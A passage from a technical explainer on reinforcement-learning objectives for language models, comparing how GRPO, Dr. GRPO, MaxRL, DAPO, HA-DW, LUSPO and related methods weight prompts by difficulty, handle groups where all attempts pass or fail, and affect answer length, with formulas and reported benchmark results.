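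Groups of eight also limit what the division can do. Among mixed groups, the multiplier 1/σ ranges only from 2.0 to 3.0, so one prompt can gain at most a factor of 1.5 over another. Zhou and colleagues also used groups of eight when they compared the same three treatments on three models, although their Dr. GRPO runs changed the handling of length as well. Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks showed no steady winner:

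| Model | GRPO | Whole-batch division | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 39.6% | 39.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 49.3% | 48.6% |

Ge and colleagues also propose a variant, IS-GRPO, that keeps the division by the standard deviation but samples prompts in proportion to it. A prompt with twice the standard deviation is drawn twice as often and gets half the multiplier, so the two effects cancel on average and IS-GRPO optimises the average pass rate, as Dr. GRPO does. It had the highest score in the three-seed 7B comparison, 87.1%. The curvature argument is therefore compatible with Liu and colleagues' choice of goal, because a developer can take longer steps on extreme prompts without making them count for more overall.

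### MaxRL and the logarithm of the pass rate

MaxRL divides the centred marks by the group mean, so hard prompts count for more. Unlike GRPO, it does not also favour easy ones. In large groups, its difficulty weight is 1/p, which is 20 at a pass rate of 5%, 2 at 50% and 1.05 at 95%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* justifies this weighting by arguing that reinforcement learning is needed only because the answer has to be sampled, which is no reason to abandon the logarithmic objective used in supervised learning.

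The logarithm is also connected to pass@k, through its power series:

$$\log p = \log\big(1-(1-p)\big) = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that k attempts all fail, which is 1 − pass@k. Taking the gradient removes the constants:

$$\nabla \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p = \frac{\nabla p}{p}.$$

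The second step uses the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, which is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and the last step sums a geometric series. Maximising log p therefore improves pass@k for every k at once, with weight 1/k.

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of this sum. At a pass rate of 50%, that term supplies half of the full weight of 2. At 1%, it supplies a hundredth of the full weight of 100, and it takes 69 terms to reach half of that weight. With G attempts per prompt, MaxRL includes only the first G terms, or G − 1 in the practical version that subtracts the mean. In the practical version, a prompt with a 1% pass rate gets a weight of about 14 with 16 attempts and about 72 with 128.

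The researchers first tested MaxRL on a task where they could also maximise the logarithm exactly. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, with a reward of 1 for naming the right class. With enough samples per picture, MaxRL closely followed ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE, starting from the same low pass rates, made almost no progress.

Next they trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on a million mazes, with between 4 and 128 attempts at each. MaxRL with 4 attempts beat leave-one-out REINFORCE (Dr. GRPO's advantage up to a constant) with 128. With 16 attempts, it beat GRPO with 128. Both results held for every pass@k they measured, including pass@1.

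The GSM8K experiment trained a 360-million-parameter model for up to 50 passes over the same data, with 128 attempts per prompt. MaxRL started more slowly, and a developer who stopped after 10 passes would have preferred GRPO. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE reached their best pass@1 at about that point, while MaxRL overtook them after around 30 passes and went on to a higher peak. Pass@k fell a great deal with the other two methods, but with MaxRL it stayed above the untrained model's for much of the run.

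The largest experiment used Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, about 50,000 mathematics problems, 16 attempts per prompt and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. At high k, its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same coverage.

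During training, MaxRL also found at least one correct answer to more of the prompts than GRPO did, which suggests why favouring hard prompts might help later in training. The policy learns nothing from a prompt it never passes, so if it keeps passing the hard ones occasionally, it has more prompts to learn from. Longer steps may explain part of MaxRL's gain, since a group with one pass in 16 gets a factor of 0.94 under MaxRL and 0.24 under GRPO. But longer steps alone are unlikely to cause a slower start.

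*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to graded rewards by taking the logarithm of the chance of exceeding each possible score.

### Which prompts improve fastest

Decugis and colleagues ask how fast each method improves prompts of different difficulty. They write the advantage as

$$A = c(p)\,(r-b),$$

where r is the mark, b is the baseline and c(p) is the difficulty weight. The baseline governs the balance between passes and failures, while c governs the balance between prompts. The expected update on a prompt is proportional to $c(p)\,p(1-p)$, and the pass rate at which this product peaks is the method's focus.

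| Method | c(p) | c(p) p(1 − p) | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | $p(1-p)$ | 50% |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 50% |
| Training for pass@k | $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ | $kp(1-p)^k$ | 1/(k + 1) |
| Power α | $(1-p)^{\alpha-1}$ | $p(1-p)^\alpha$ | 1/(α + 1) |
| MaxRL | 1/p | 1 − p | close to 0 |

The paper adds Power α, which is designed to move the focus smoothly. With α = 2, it multiplies Dr. GRPO's advantages by the share of attempts that failed, which puts the focus at a pass rate of one third. The multiplier is 7/8 for a group with one pass in eight attempts and 1/8 for a group with seven.

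The focus affects how much a model gains from extra attempts. Over a set of prompts, the share that k attempts leave unsolved often follows a power law,

$$1-\text{pass@}k \propto k^{-b},$$

where b is now the slope of the curve and has nothing to do with the baseline. A steep slope means that few prompts have pass rates near zero. To see how training changes it, Decugis and colleagues track each prompt's log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and fit

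$$\ell_{\text{after}} = \Lambda + \nu\,\ell_{\text{before}} + \text{noise}.$$

The shift Λ is the improvement that all prompts share. The stretch ν shows whether easy or hard prompts gained more. Every prompt gains the same amount if ν is 1, and easier prompts gain more than harder ones if ν is above 1. When the pass rate p is close to zero, ℓ is approximately log p, so training turns p into about $e^\Lambda p^\nu$ and divides the slope by roughly ν.

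Dr. GRPO's focus, a pass rate of 50%, was higher than the pass rates of most training prompts. The easier prompts were therefore closer to the focus, and the model improved faster on them than on the hard ones. The gap between them widened, which flattened the curve. The measured stretch was 1.23. Decugis and colleagues had predicted 1.19 from the weight and the pass rates alone, without fitting any parameters.

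They took these measurements while training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to repair software over as many as 128 turns, with eight attempts per task. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests, the slopes were:

| Model | Slope b | Failures left after ten times as many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.39 | 41% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.34 | 46% |
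| MaxRL | 0.37 | 43% |
| Power α = 2 | 0.39 | 41% |

The last column follows from the power law. A flatter curve can still be higher, and Dr. GRPO produced the largest shared shift of the three methods. Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks absent from training and from 0.44 to 0.74 on trained tasks, so most of a prompt's improvement evidently came from training on other prompts. Its own weight therefore explains only a small part of its progress.

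On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, methods with a focus between 25% and 40% achieved the best pass@100. For a 7-billion-parameter model, Power α = 2 reached 66.0% and Dr. GRPO reached 62.5%. Training directly for pass@8, which has a focus near 11%, reached 61.1%, though the tested version also ignores failed attempts. Emphasising moderately hard prompts seems to have worked best.

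### What favouring hard prompts costs

Hard prompts produce few passes, so estimates of their gradients are poor. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group needs 11 attempts to deliver 95% of the large-group GRPO update when the pass rate is 50%, but 69 attempts when it is 5%.

If a method averages the gradients of the K passing attempts and multiplies the result by a factor a, Zheng shows that differences among those attempts add variance proportional to a²/K. MaxRL in its simplest form always uses a = 1, so a group with one pass has eight times as much of this variance as a group with eight passes. REINFORCE uses a = K/G, where G is the number of attempts, so a group with one pass in eight attempts has a sixty-fourth of the variance it would have under MaxRL. Zheng's family of weights, $p^{-\gamma}$, can favour hard prompts more strongly than MaxRL does. With γ = 2 and eight attempts, a single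 pass gets a factor of 4.5 and adds about 20 times as much variance as under MaxRL.

Some prompts are hard because they are faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution fails, and the policy passes only when it repeats the key's error. Such a prompt has a pass rate near zero, so weighting by 1/p gives it one of the largest weights in the batch. In a group of eight, one accidental match gets an advantage of +7 from MaxRL and +0.875 from Dr. GRPO. Decugis and colleagues warn that the problem grows during training, because as the policy learns to solve the sound prompts, those still unsolved are often noisy or too hard for it, and a fixed preference for hard prompts devotes a growing share of each update to them.

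Prompts of different difficulty can also interfere with one another. *Why Pass@k Optimization Can Degrade Pass@1* (Barakat, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), cited by Decugis and colleagues, showed that gradients from such prompts conflict in language models.

A small calculation shows how such a conflict can lower pass@1. Suppose one prompt has a pass rate of 60% and another has a pass rate of 2%. For each prompt, the difference between the average passing and failing gradients has length 1, and the two differences point slightly against each other, with a cosine of −0.2. (In Ge and colleagues' 1.5B run, the cosines between prompts' gradients had a standard deviation of about 0.13 late in training.) The table gives the change in each pass rate, in percentage points, after a step of length 0.1 with each method's large-group weights.

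| Method | Prompt at 60% | Prompt at 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +2.39 | −0.02 | +1.18 |
| GRPO | +2.30 | +0.02 | +1.16 |
| MaxRL | +0.50 | +0.18 | +0.34 |
| Training for pass@8 | −0.43 | +0.20 | −0.12 |

Training for pass@8 gives the hard prompt 530 times the weight of the easy one, so the hard prompt almost entirely determines the step, and the success rate on the easy one falls. Pass@8 still improves, because the hard prompt gains about 1.4 points on that measure and the easy prompt was already near 100%. Dr. GRPO's step instead raises the success rate on the easy prompt and lowers it on the hard one. A developer whose users see only one answer would prefer Dr. GRPO's step, while one who can sample many answers and check them would prefer the step for pass@8.

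*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that the extra weight GRPO gives to prompts with pass rates near 100% contributes to its loss of pass@k when the training data contain many easy prompts. Zhou and colleagues worry instead about giving easy prompts too little weight, since a policy that concentrates on prompts of medium difficulty might forget how to solve simple ones. Neither paper tests its concern in isolation.

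### Weights that change during training

If the best weight depends on what the policy can already do, a fixed weight will suit only part of a run. Decugis and colleagues therefore designed a schedule called FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy). It uses the Power α formula and recomputes α as training goes on:

$$\alpha = \frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p},$$

where $\hat p$ is a running average of the pass rate over recent batches. Since the focus of Power α is 1/(α + 1), this choice places it exactly at $\hat p$. When the policy passes a quarter of its attempts, α is 3 and hard prompts get extra weight. At one half, α is 1 and the difficulty weight is Dr. GRPO's. Above that, α falls below 1 and FADE favours easier prompts. FADE also gives failures more weight when entropy drops too low, so its scores reflect two changes at once.

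| Model and test | Dr. GRPO | Power α = 2 | FADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 37.4% | 40.3% | 40.7% |
| 7B, LiveCodeBench, pass@100 | 62.5% | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 62.0% | 61.2% | 63.1% |
| 32B, LiveCodeBench, pass@100 | 83.7% | 82.9% | 85.3% |
| 32B, AIME 2024, pass@1 | 58.4% | 41.2% | 64.6% |
| 32B, AIME 2024, pass@100 | 94.9% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

The fixed preference for hard prompts helped the smaller model but not the larger one. Its worst result was on AIME, where it fell 17 points behind Dr. GRPO at pass@1. The reinforcement learning had used only programming problems, so AIME measured how well the training carried over to mathematics. FADE (in a slightly different version for AIME) did better than Dr. GRPO everywhere except pass@100 on AIME. On an earlier release of LiveCodeBench, the 7B model did marginally better with Power α = 2 than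 with FADE.

Zhou and colleagues' method, DARO, treats all prompts with the same number of passes as one task and learns a weight w for each task while training the model. The total loss adds up $wL - \log w$ over the tasks, where L is the task's own loss. For a positive L, each term is smallest at w = 1/L, so every level of difficulty contributes equally. DARO averaged 21.4%, 40.6% and 50.8% on the three models in their comparison, while DAPO, a relative of GRPO that also discards unanimous groups, averaged 20.3%, 40.1% and 48.4%.

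## What happens when every attempt passes or every attempt fails?

GRPO learns from a group's rewards only if the group contains both passes and failures. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so subtracting the mean leaves zero for every attempt. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the mean, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which is zero too. Software adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so the result is 0 rather than an undefined 0/0. With either method, the rewards make no attempt more or less likely. A KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still acts on the group.

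### How often groups are unanimous

If the attempts are independent, all G pass with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{unanimous}) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With a pass rate of 5%, the chance that eight attempts all get the same result is about 66%, almost entirely from the case where all eight fail ($0.95^8$). At a pass rate of 50%, the chance is 2/256, or under 1%.

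| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 20% or 80% | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 10% or 90% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 1% or 99% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to the Big-Math pass rates and estimated that 44% of the problems would give a group of eight attempts that all pass or all fail. Drawing groups of eight from the 64 recorded attempts gave 43%.

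That estimate describes one fixed model, but the share of unanimous groups changes during training. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it rose towards 100% as the policy mastered its prompts. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of prompts with only passing attempts kept rising in a real run. The compute spent on those attempts is wasted, and the effective batch shrinks. If 44% of 512 groups are unanimous, only 287 prompts contribute to the update, which makes it noisier than the developer planned.

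### How many attempts a prompt needs

More attempts make unanimous groups rarer. Bay and Yearick calculated how large a group must be before GRPO's average update comes close to its large-group value. For a tolerated shortfall ε, their approximation is

$$G \approx \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\, p(1-p)}.$$

The exact requirements are somewhat higher, mainly because the approximation undercounts unanimous groups:

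| Pass rate | 90% of the large-group update | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 attempts | 11 | 51 |
| 30% or 70% | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 10% or 90% | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 5% or 95% | 42 | 69 | 273 |

These figures apply to GRPO. With G attempts per prompt, Dr. GRPO's average update is (G − 1)/G of its large-group value at every pass rate, so 20 attempts give 95% of that value.

Enlarging every group is an inefficient way to get more mixed groups. On Big-Math, going from 8 to 64 attempts per prompt multiplies the sampling by eight but raises the share of mixed groups only from 56% to 83%.

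### Dynamic sampling

Yu and colleagues, at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, chose to replace the unanimous groups instead. Their dynamic sampling works as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts, sample 16 attempts at each and mark them.
2. Throw away every group in which all 16 pass or all 16 fail.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
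5. Once it is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

The implementation in NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* keeps every group whose rewards have a standard deviation above zero and lets the developer draw extra prompts from the start.

Replacing unanimous groups requires extra sampling. If 44% of groups are unanimous, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many attempts. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it took 3.5 times as many. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also warns of this overhead. Yu and colleagues nevertheless report little change in total training time, because extra shorter answers add little delay when all processors must wait for the longest answer before an update, and because the policy needed fewer updates to reach the same score.

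Their ablation, on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, added one change at a time:

| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + a higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for very long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points, but Yu and colleagues tested it only with the other four changes already in place. The three-model comparison by Zhou and colleagues, described earlier, isolates its effect better because their GRPO and DAPO runs differed only in dynamic sampling. It raised the average score by 1.6 and 0.5 points on two models and lowered it by 1.0 on the third. The DAPO runs generated groups for 384 prompts to fill each batch of 128, so they did three times the sampling without reliably improving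 scores. Training lasted only 300 steps, though, and dynamic sampling should matter more in long runs, as more prompts become easy.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with the full DAPO recipe on newer models. The average over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.7% with GRPO to 34.6% with DAPO for Qwen3-4B, and from 37.7% to 41.5% for Qwen3-8B.

Dynamic sampling averages over mixed groups alone, which raises every prompt's expected contribution by the same factor, so hard prompts do not gain weight relative to others. A prompt with a 5% pass rate still gives a mixed group only 34% of the times it is sampled, and the software replaces a discarded group with one from a different prompt.

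### Filtering and ordering prompts

A developer can also remove unhelpful prompts before training. The model attempts every prompt several times, and the developer keeps the prompts with an intermediate pass rate, or those closest to 50%. Zhou and colleagues similarly trained Llama-3.1-8B on an easier subset of 11,000 of their 45,000 problems because it was weaker at reasoning than the Qwen models.

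Filtering once takes one round of attempts over the whole collection, but its decisions soon go out of date. It also makes mistakes that dynamic sampling would correct later. With eight test attempts, a prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 66% chance of failing all eight, in which case a one-off filter would remove it for good.

Repeating the filter during training solves this but takes more compute. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers rounds in which the model attempts each of 5,120 candidate problems 16 times, the developer picks 1,280 of them, and the model then trains on 128 attempts at each chosen problem. Choosing the problems takes half as many attempts as training on them.

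They also argue that an intermediate pass rate is a poor guide to usefulness, because a problem with random marks has a pass rate near 50% and a filter for intermediate pass rates would select it. Their own method computes the policy gradient on a small set of trusted problems and favours candidate problems whose gradients point the same way. It adds about 65% overhead to training. It beat the existing selection methods they tried in tests with unreliable marks, with an unbalanced mix of problems and with many unhelpful problems.

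A curriculum, which orders prompts from easy to hard, relies on the policy improving before it reaches the harder ones. If training on easier prompts raises a prompt's pass rate from 5% to 20%, the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed rises from 34% to 83%, so waiting cuts the average number of attempts needed per mixed group by more than half. The developer needs difficulty estimates that suit the current policy, and prompts left until last get less training. GradAlign produces an adaptive curriculum by rescoring the candidate prompts in each round, but it orders them by usefulness instead of difficulty.

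### Adaptive numbers of attempts

Bay and Yearick point out that using one group size for all prompts gives too many attempts to prompts of medium difficulty and too few to very easy or very hard ones. The obvious alternative is to give each prompt as many attempts as it needs, for instance by drawing new groups of eight until one contains both a pass and a fail. This takes an average of 8 attempts at a pass rate of 50%, 24 at 5% and 104 at 1%. The procedure needs a cap because it would never end on a prompt that the policy cannot pass.

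Unlike dynamic sampling, this procedure changes the objective. Every prompt now contributes one mixed group, however rare mixed groups are for it. Dr. GRPO's difficulty weight, normally the same for all prompts, becomes

$$\frac{7/8}{1-p^8-(1-p)^8},$$

which is 0.9 at a pass rate of 50%, 2.6 at 5% and 11.3 at 1%. On very hard prompts it grows in proportion to 1/p, as MaxRL's weight does, and it grows in the same way on very easy ones. A developer who wants to keep the original objective has to multiply each group's update by the estimated probability that a group is mixed.

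### Learning from unanimous groups

The advantages in a unanimous group are zero only because the baseline is the group's own mean. Bay and Yearick mention methods that compare each mark with a fixed reference instead. With a reference of 0.5, every attempt in an all-pass group gets +0.5 and every attempt in an all-fail group gets −0.5. Unanimous groups also get nonzero advantages when marks of +1 and −1 are used directly as advantages, as in the slower *Clipping Bottleneck* run described earlier.

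Using a fixed baseline requires no extra attempts, but it adds noise. At a pass rate of 5%, the average squared weight on an attempt is 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5, compared with 0.0475 when the baseline is the true pass rate. The expected gradient is still the gradient of the pass rate, ∇p, which is zero for a prompt that the policy can never pass. Lowering the probability of eight wrong answers to such a prompt therefore doesn't, on average, move the policy towards a right one. Partial credit can also break the tie between failed attempts by scoring some above others.

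### Is the group-relative advantage biased?

In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the mixed groups that remain after removing groups where every attempt passed or every attempt failed. They compare each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, with its reward minus the true pass rate. They prove that in mixed groups the advantage is too low on average when the true pass rate is below 50% and too high when it is above 50%.

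The smallest possible group shows why. Suppose the policy passes a prompt 10% of the time and makes two attempts.

| Outcome | Share of groups | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 81% | none occurs | 0 |
| One of each | 18% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both pass | 1% | 0 | none occurs |

For a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1, using that rate as the baseline gives a pass +0.9 and a failure −0.1. A pair with one pass and one failure always has a mean of 0.5, so using that mean as the baseline gives +0.5 and −0.5, which is too little credit for the pass and too much blame for the failure. Requiring at least one pass removes the pairs in which both attempts fail, which are evidence of how hard the prompt is.

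For larger groups, Yang, Chen and colleagues derive the average advantage in mixed groups:

$$\text{pass: } \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}}, \qquad \text{failure: } -\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

With eight attempts, these give:

| Attempt | With the true pass rate | Average in mixed groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass rate 10% | +0.900 | +0.788 | 0.875 |
| Failure, pass rate 10% | −0.100 | −0.168 | 1.68 |
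| Pass, pass rate 90% | +0.100 | +0.168 | 1.68 |
| Failure, pass rate 90% | −0.900 | −0.788 | 0.875 |

So a pass earns too little on a hard prompt and too much on a very easy one. (For groups of eight, the overestimate for passes begins at a pass rate of about 74%.)

This is compatible with Bay and Yearick's result that centring on the group mean is unbiased up to the constant (G − 1)/G, because the two results average over different attempts. In 100 of the pairs above, there are 20 passes and 180 failures. With the true pass rate as the baseline, the passes would receive a total of +18 and the failures −18. With the group mean as the baseline, only the 18 mixed pairs contribute, so the passes receive +9 and the failures −9. Both totals are halved, which matches (G − 1)/G for G = 2.

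The same calculation applies to groups of eight. At a pass rate of 10%, a pass gets 7/8 of its proper advantage, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up the difference. A failure in a mixed group gets 1.68 times its proper advantage, but 48% of all failures are in all-fail groups and get nothing. Averaged over all failures, the ratio is again 7/8. Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves state that the group mean is unbiased when the average includes the all-pass and all-fail groups.

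Deleting groups that contributed zero cannot bias the total update, which is what matters for training. The conditional result therefore doesn't show that Dr. GRPO, with or without dynamic sampling, moves the policy in the wrong direction on average. The result does matter to a developer who redraws the same prompt until a group contains both passes and failures.

GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which limits the advantage a pass can have in a small group. At a pass rate of 5%, a pass has an advantage of 4.36 in a very large group, but never more than 2.65 in a group of eight. Yang, Chen and colleagues prove that passes on prompts this hard stay underweighted after the division. This is a drawback only if the developer wants the objective that GRPO would optimise with very large groups.

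### The history-based correction

Yang, Chen and colleagues' remedy, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), changes the advantages in mixed groups. It keeps a running estimate C of the policy's overall pass rate, which moves towards the share of passes in each new batch. It moves faster when C has recently been unstable. The method then compares the share of passes in each group, $\hat p$, with C. If the prompt is harder than usual, passes get the larger of the two multipliers below and failures the smaller. If it is easier than usual, failures get the larger one:

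$$\lambda\, e^{+|\hat p - C|} \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda\, e^{-|\hat p - C|}.$$

The main experiments match a λ of 1.3. If C is 0.5 and one attempt in eight passes, the pass's advantage is multiplied by 1.89 and the failures' advantages by 0.89.

The models trained on 7,500 problems from MATH with groups of eight. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO + HA-DW | DAPO | DAPO + HA-DW |
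|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5% | 48.7% | 46.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6% | 52.5% | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.7% | 27.1% | 26.5% | 28.1% |

Over five repeated GRPO runs with the 4B model, the gains ranged from 1.4 to 3.2 points depending on the benchmark and were well above the variation between runs. The average gain was 1.5 points when the number of generated tokens was held equal.

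The gains are real, but removing bias may not have caused them. The 4B model scored 47.4% with λ = 1, so more than half of its 2.2-point gain came from raising λ to 1.3. The constant λ multiplies all advantages equally, so it cannot correct an error that depends on difficulty. The history contributed little, since fixing C at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 still gave between 47.8% and 48.1%.

Gan and colleagues start from a similar calculation. They find that at a pass rate of 10% with groups of eight, discarding unanimous groups multiplies the average advantage of a failure by 1.92 and leaves that of a pass almost unchanged. They conclude that dynamic sampling teaches the policy to avoid wrong answers instead of reinforcing rare correct ones. But the factor of 1.92 arises because the average no longer includes the zeros from all-fail groups. Within every mixed group, the advantages of passes and failures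 still sum to zero. Their remedy doubles the advantage of each pass when fewer than half of a group's attempts pass. It raised DAPO's average score from 34.6% to 39.6% on Qwen3-4B and from 41.5% to 46.9% on Qwen3-8B.

A likelier explanation for both remedies is that they change the difficulty weight. Multiplying the advantages of passes by a and those of failures by b multiplies GRPO's large-group weight by

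$$a(1-p) + bp.$$

Gan and colleagues' method multiplies the weight of a hard prompt by 2 − p, where p is the pass rate. A prompt with a 10% pass rate therefore counts 1.9 times as much as before, while prompts above 50% keep their weight. For HA-DW with C = 0.5, the factor is 1.77 at a pass rate of one in eight or seven in eight, and 1.3 at one half. Most of HA-DW's benefit seems to come from the extra weight on hard prompts. When Yang, Chen and colleagues applied HA-DW to hard prompts only, the 4B model still scored 48.2%. The benefit also depends on correct marks. After they added errors to the marks on hard prompts, HA-DW's lead over GRPO fell from 2.2 points to 0.6.

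## Why do answers grow longer during training?

R1-Zero's answers kept getting longer while DeepSeek trained it. Many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reason at greater length and to check its own work. Liu and colleagues pointed to another possible cause. GRPO's original loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, which can lengthen answers even when the extra length doesn't help. The calculations so far leave out this division.

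*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in answer length caused by the reward from those caused by the loss.

### Length that the reward favours

If longer answers to a prompt pass more often than shorter ones, any method that raises the pass rate will tend to lengthen answers. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on two sets of data. Its answers became much shorter when it trained on questions about charts, diagrams and tables, but grew longer when they added mathematics problems that need longer reasoning. Both runs used the same algorithm and loss function, so the difference came from the data.

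A reward can also favour shorter or longer answers by accident. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training on a learned, continuous score that tended to be lower for longer answers, even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. The policy shortened its answers by 35% when the score was not corrected for length, and lengthened them by 34% under the strongest correction.

Longer answers are not generally more accurate. Among 16,384 attempts in *Unlocking the Critic*, accuracy fell from 92% in the shortest tenth to 14% at the token limit. Length may not cause the mistakes, because hard problems tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones. Self-checking is not a reliable sign of better reasoning either. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "aha" in the answers of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. R1-Zero reflected on its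 work more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

### Dividing by the length of each answer

With this division, each token of attempt i has a weight of $A_i/L_i$, where $L_i$ is the attempt's length in tokens. Here are the weights for answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens:

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Failing answer, advantage −1 | −0.01 per token | −0.001 per token |
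| Passing answer, advantage +1 | +0.01 per token | +0.001 per token |

The ordinary policy gradient would give every token in the first row a weight of −1 and every token in the second row a weight of +1. GRPO instead discourages each token of the long failing answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. It therefore favours longer answers among those that fail and shorter answers among those that pass.

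The net effect depends on the pass rate. Suppose a policy chooses among four answers: a short pass, a long pass, a short failure and a long failure. Short and long answers are equally common and pass equally often. If the policy has a separately adjustable score for each answer, an ordinary gradient step leaves the share of long answers unchanged. With GRPO's division by length, the step raises that share when the pass rate is below 50% and lowers it when the pass rate is above 50%.

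Liu, Yin and colleagues state the same rule, that low accuracy lengthens answers and high accuracy shortens them. They expect the effect to be modest in GRPO, because passes and failures have equal total weight in each group. The drift also depends on how the model's parameters link the probabilities of different answers. In the four-answer example, a step that changed each answer's log-probability in proportion to its weight would leave the share of long answers unchanged at every pass rate.

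On some tasks, good answers are long. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes a model that lists the objects in crowded images. An answer that finds about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, short answers were more likely to have a positive advantage. Dividing each answer's loss by its length therefore pushed the model towards listing fewer objects. The remedy was to divide by a constant instead, as in Dr. GRPO.

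### What happened without the division

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 base model on MATH questions, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer as the reward rose in both runs, so GRPO's division cannot account for all the growth. But under GRPO, answers kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers than the one trained with GRPO, and its accuracy was similar.

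A similar contrast appeared with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that had received extra training on mathematical text. GRPO raised both accuracy and length, which could easily be mistaken for the emergence of long reasoning, but much of the growth in length disappeared with Dr. GRPO. Because Dr. GRPO drops both divisions, neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing by length.

Liu and colleagues read the code of five open-source PPO implementations (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero). All five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published objective adds up the tokens without dividing by length. This may explain why other teams had reported growing answers with PPO, which had seemed to be evidence against a flaw specific to GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training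 text fills a context of the same fixed length and the division changes only the scale of the loss.

Removing the division by length can also make answers longer. Liu, Yin and colleagues studied GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer. GSPO still divides by length, and its clipping drops whole answers from the update. Because the upper clipping limit is usually raised, more failures are dropped than passes. Passes then dominate the update, and since the division favours short passes, answers shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues propose LUSPO, which multiplies each answer's loss by its length to undo the division.

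| Model | GSPO accuracy | LUSPO accuracy | GSPO length | LUSPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four benchmarks | 37.3% | 41.3% | 2,611 tokens | 3,940 tokens |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2024 and 2025 | 68.0% | 80.0% | 6,757 tokens | 11,014 tokens |

The lengths are averages on validation problems. Both sets of experiments agree with the four-answer example, in which the same division lengthens answers when most fail and shortens them when most pass. The higher accuracy under LUSPO may not come from the extra tokens, since the change in the loss could have improved training in other ways.

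### Four ways to average the loss

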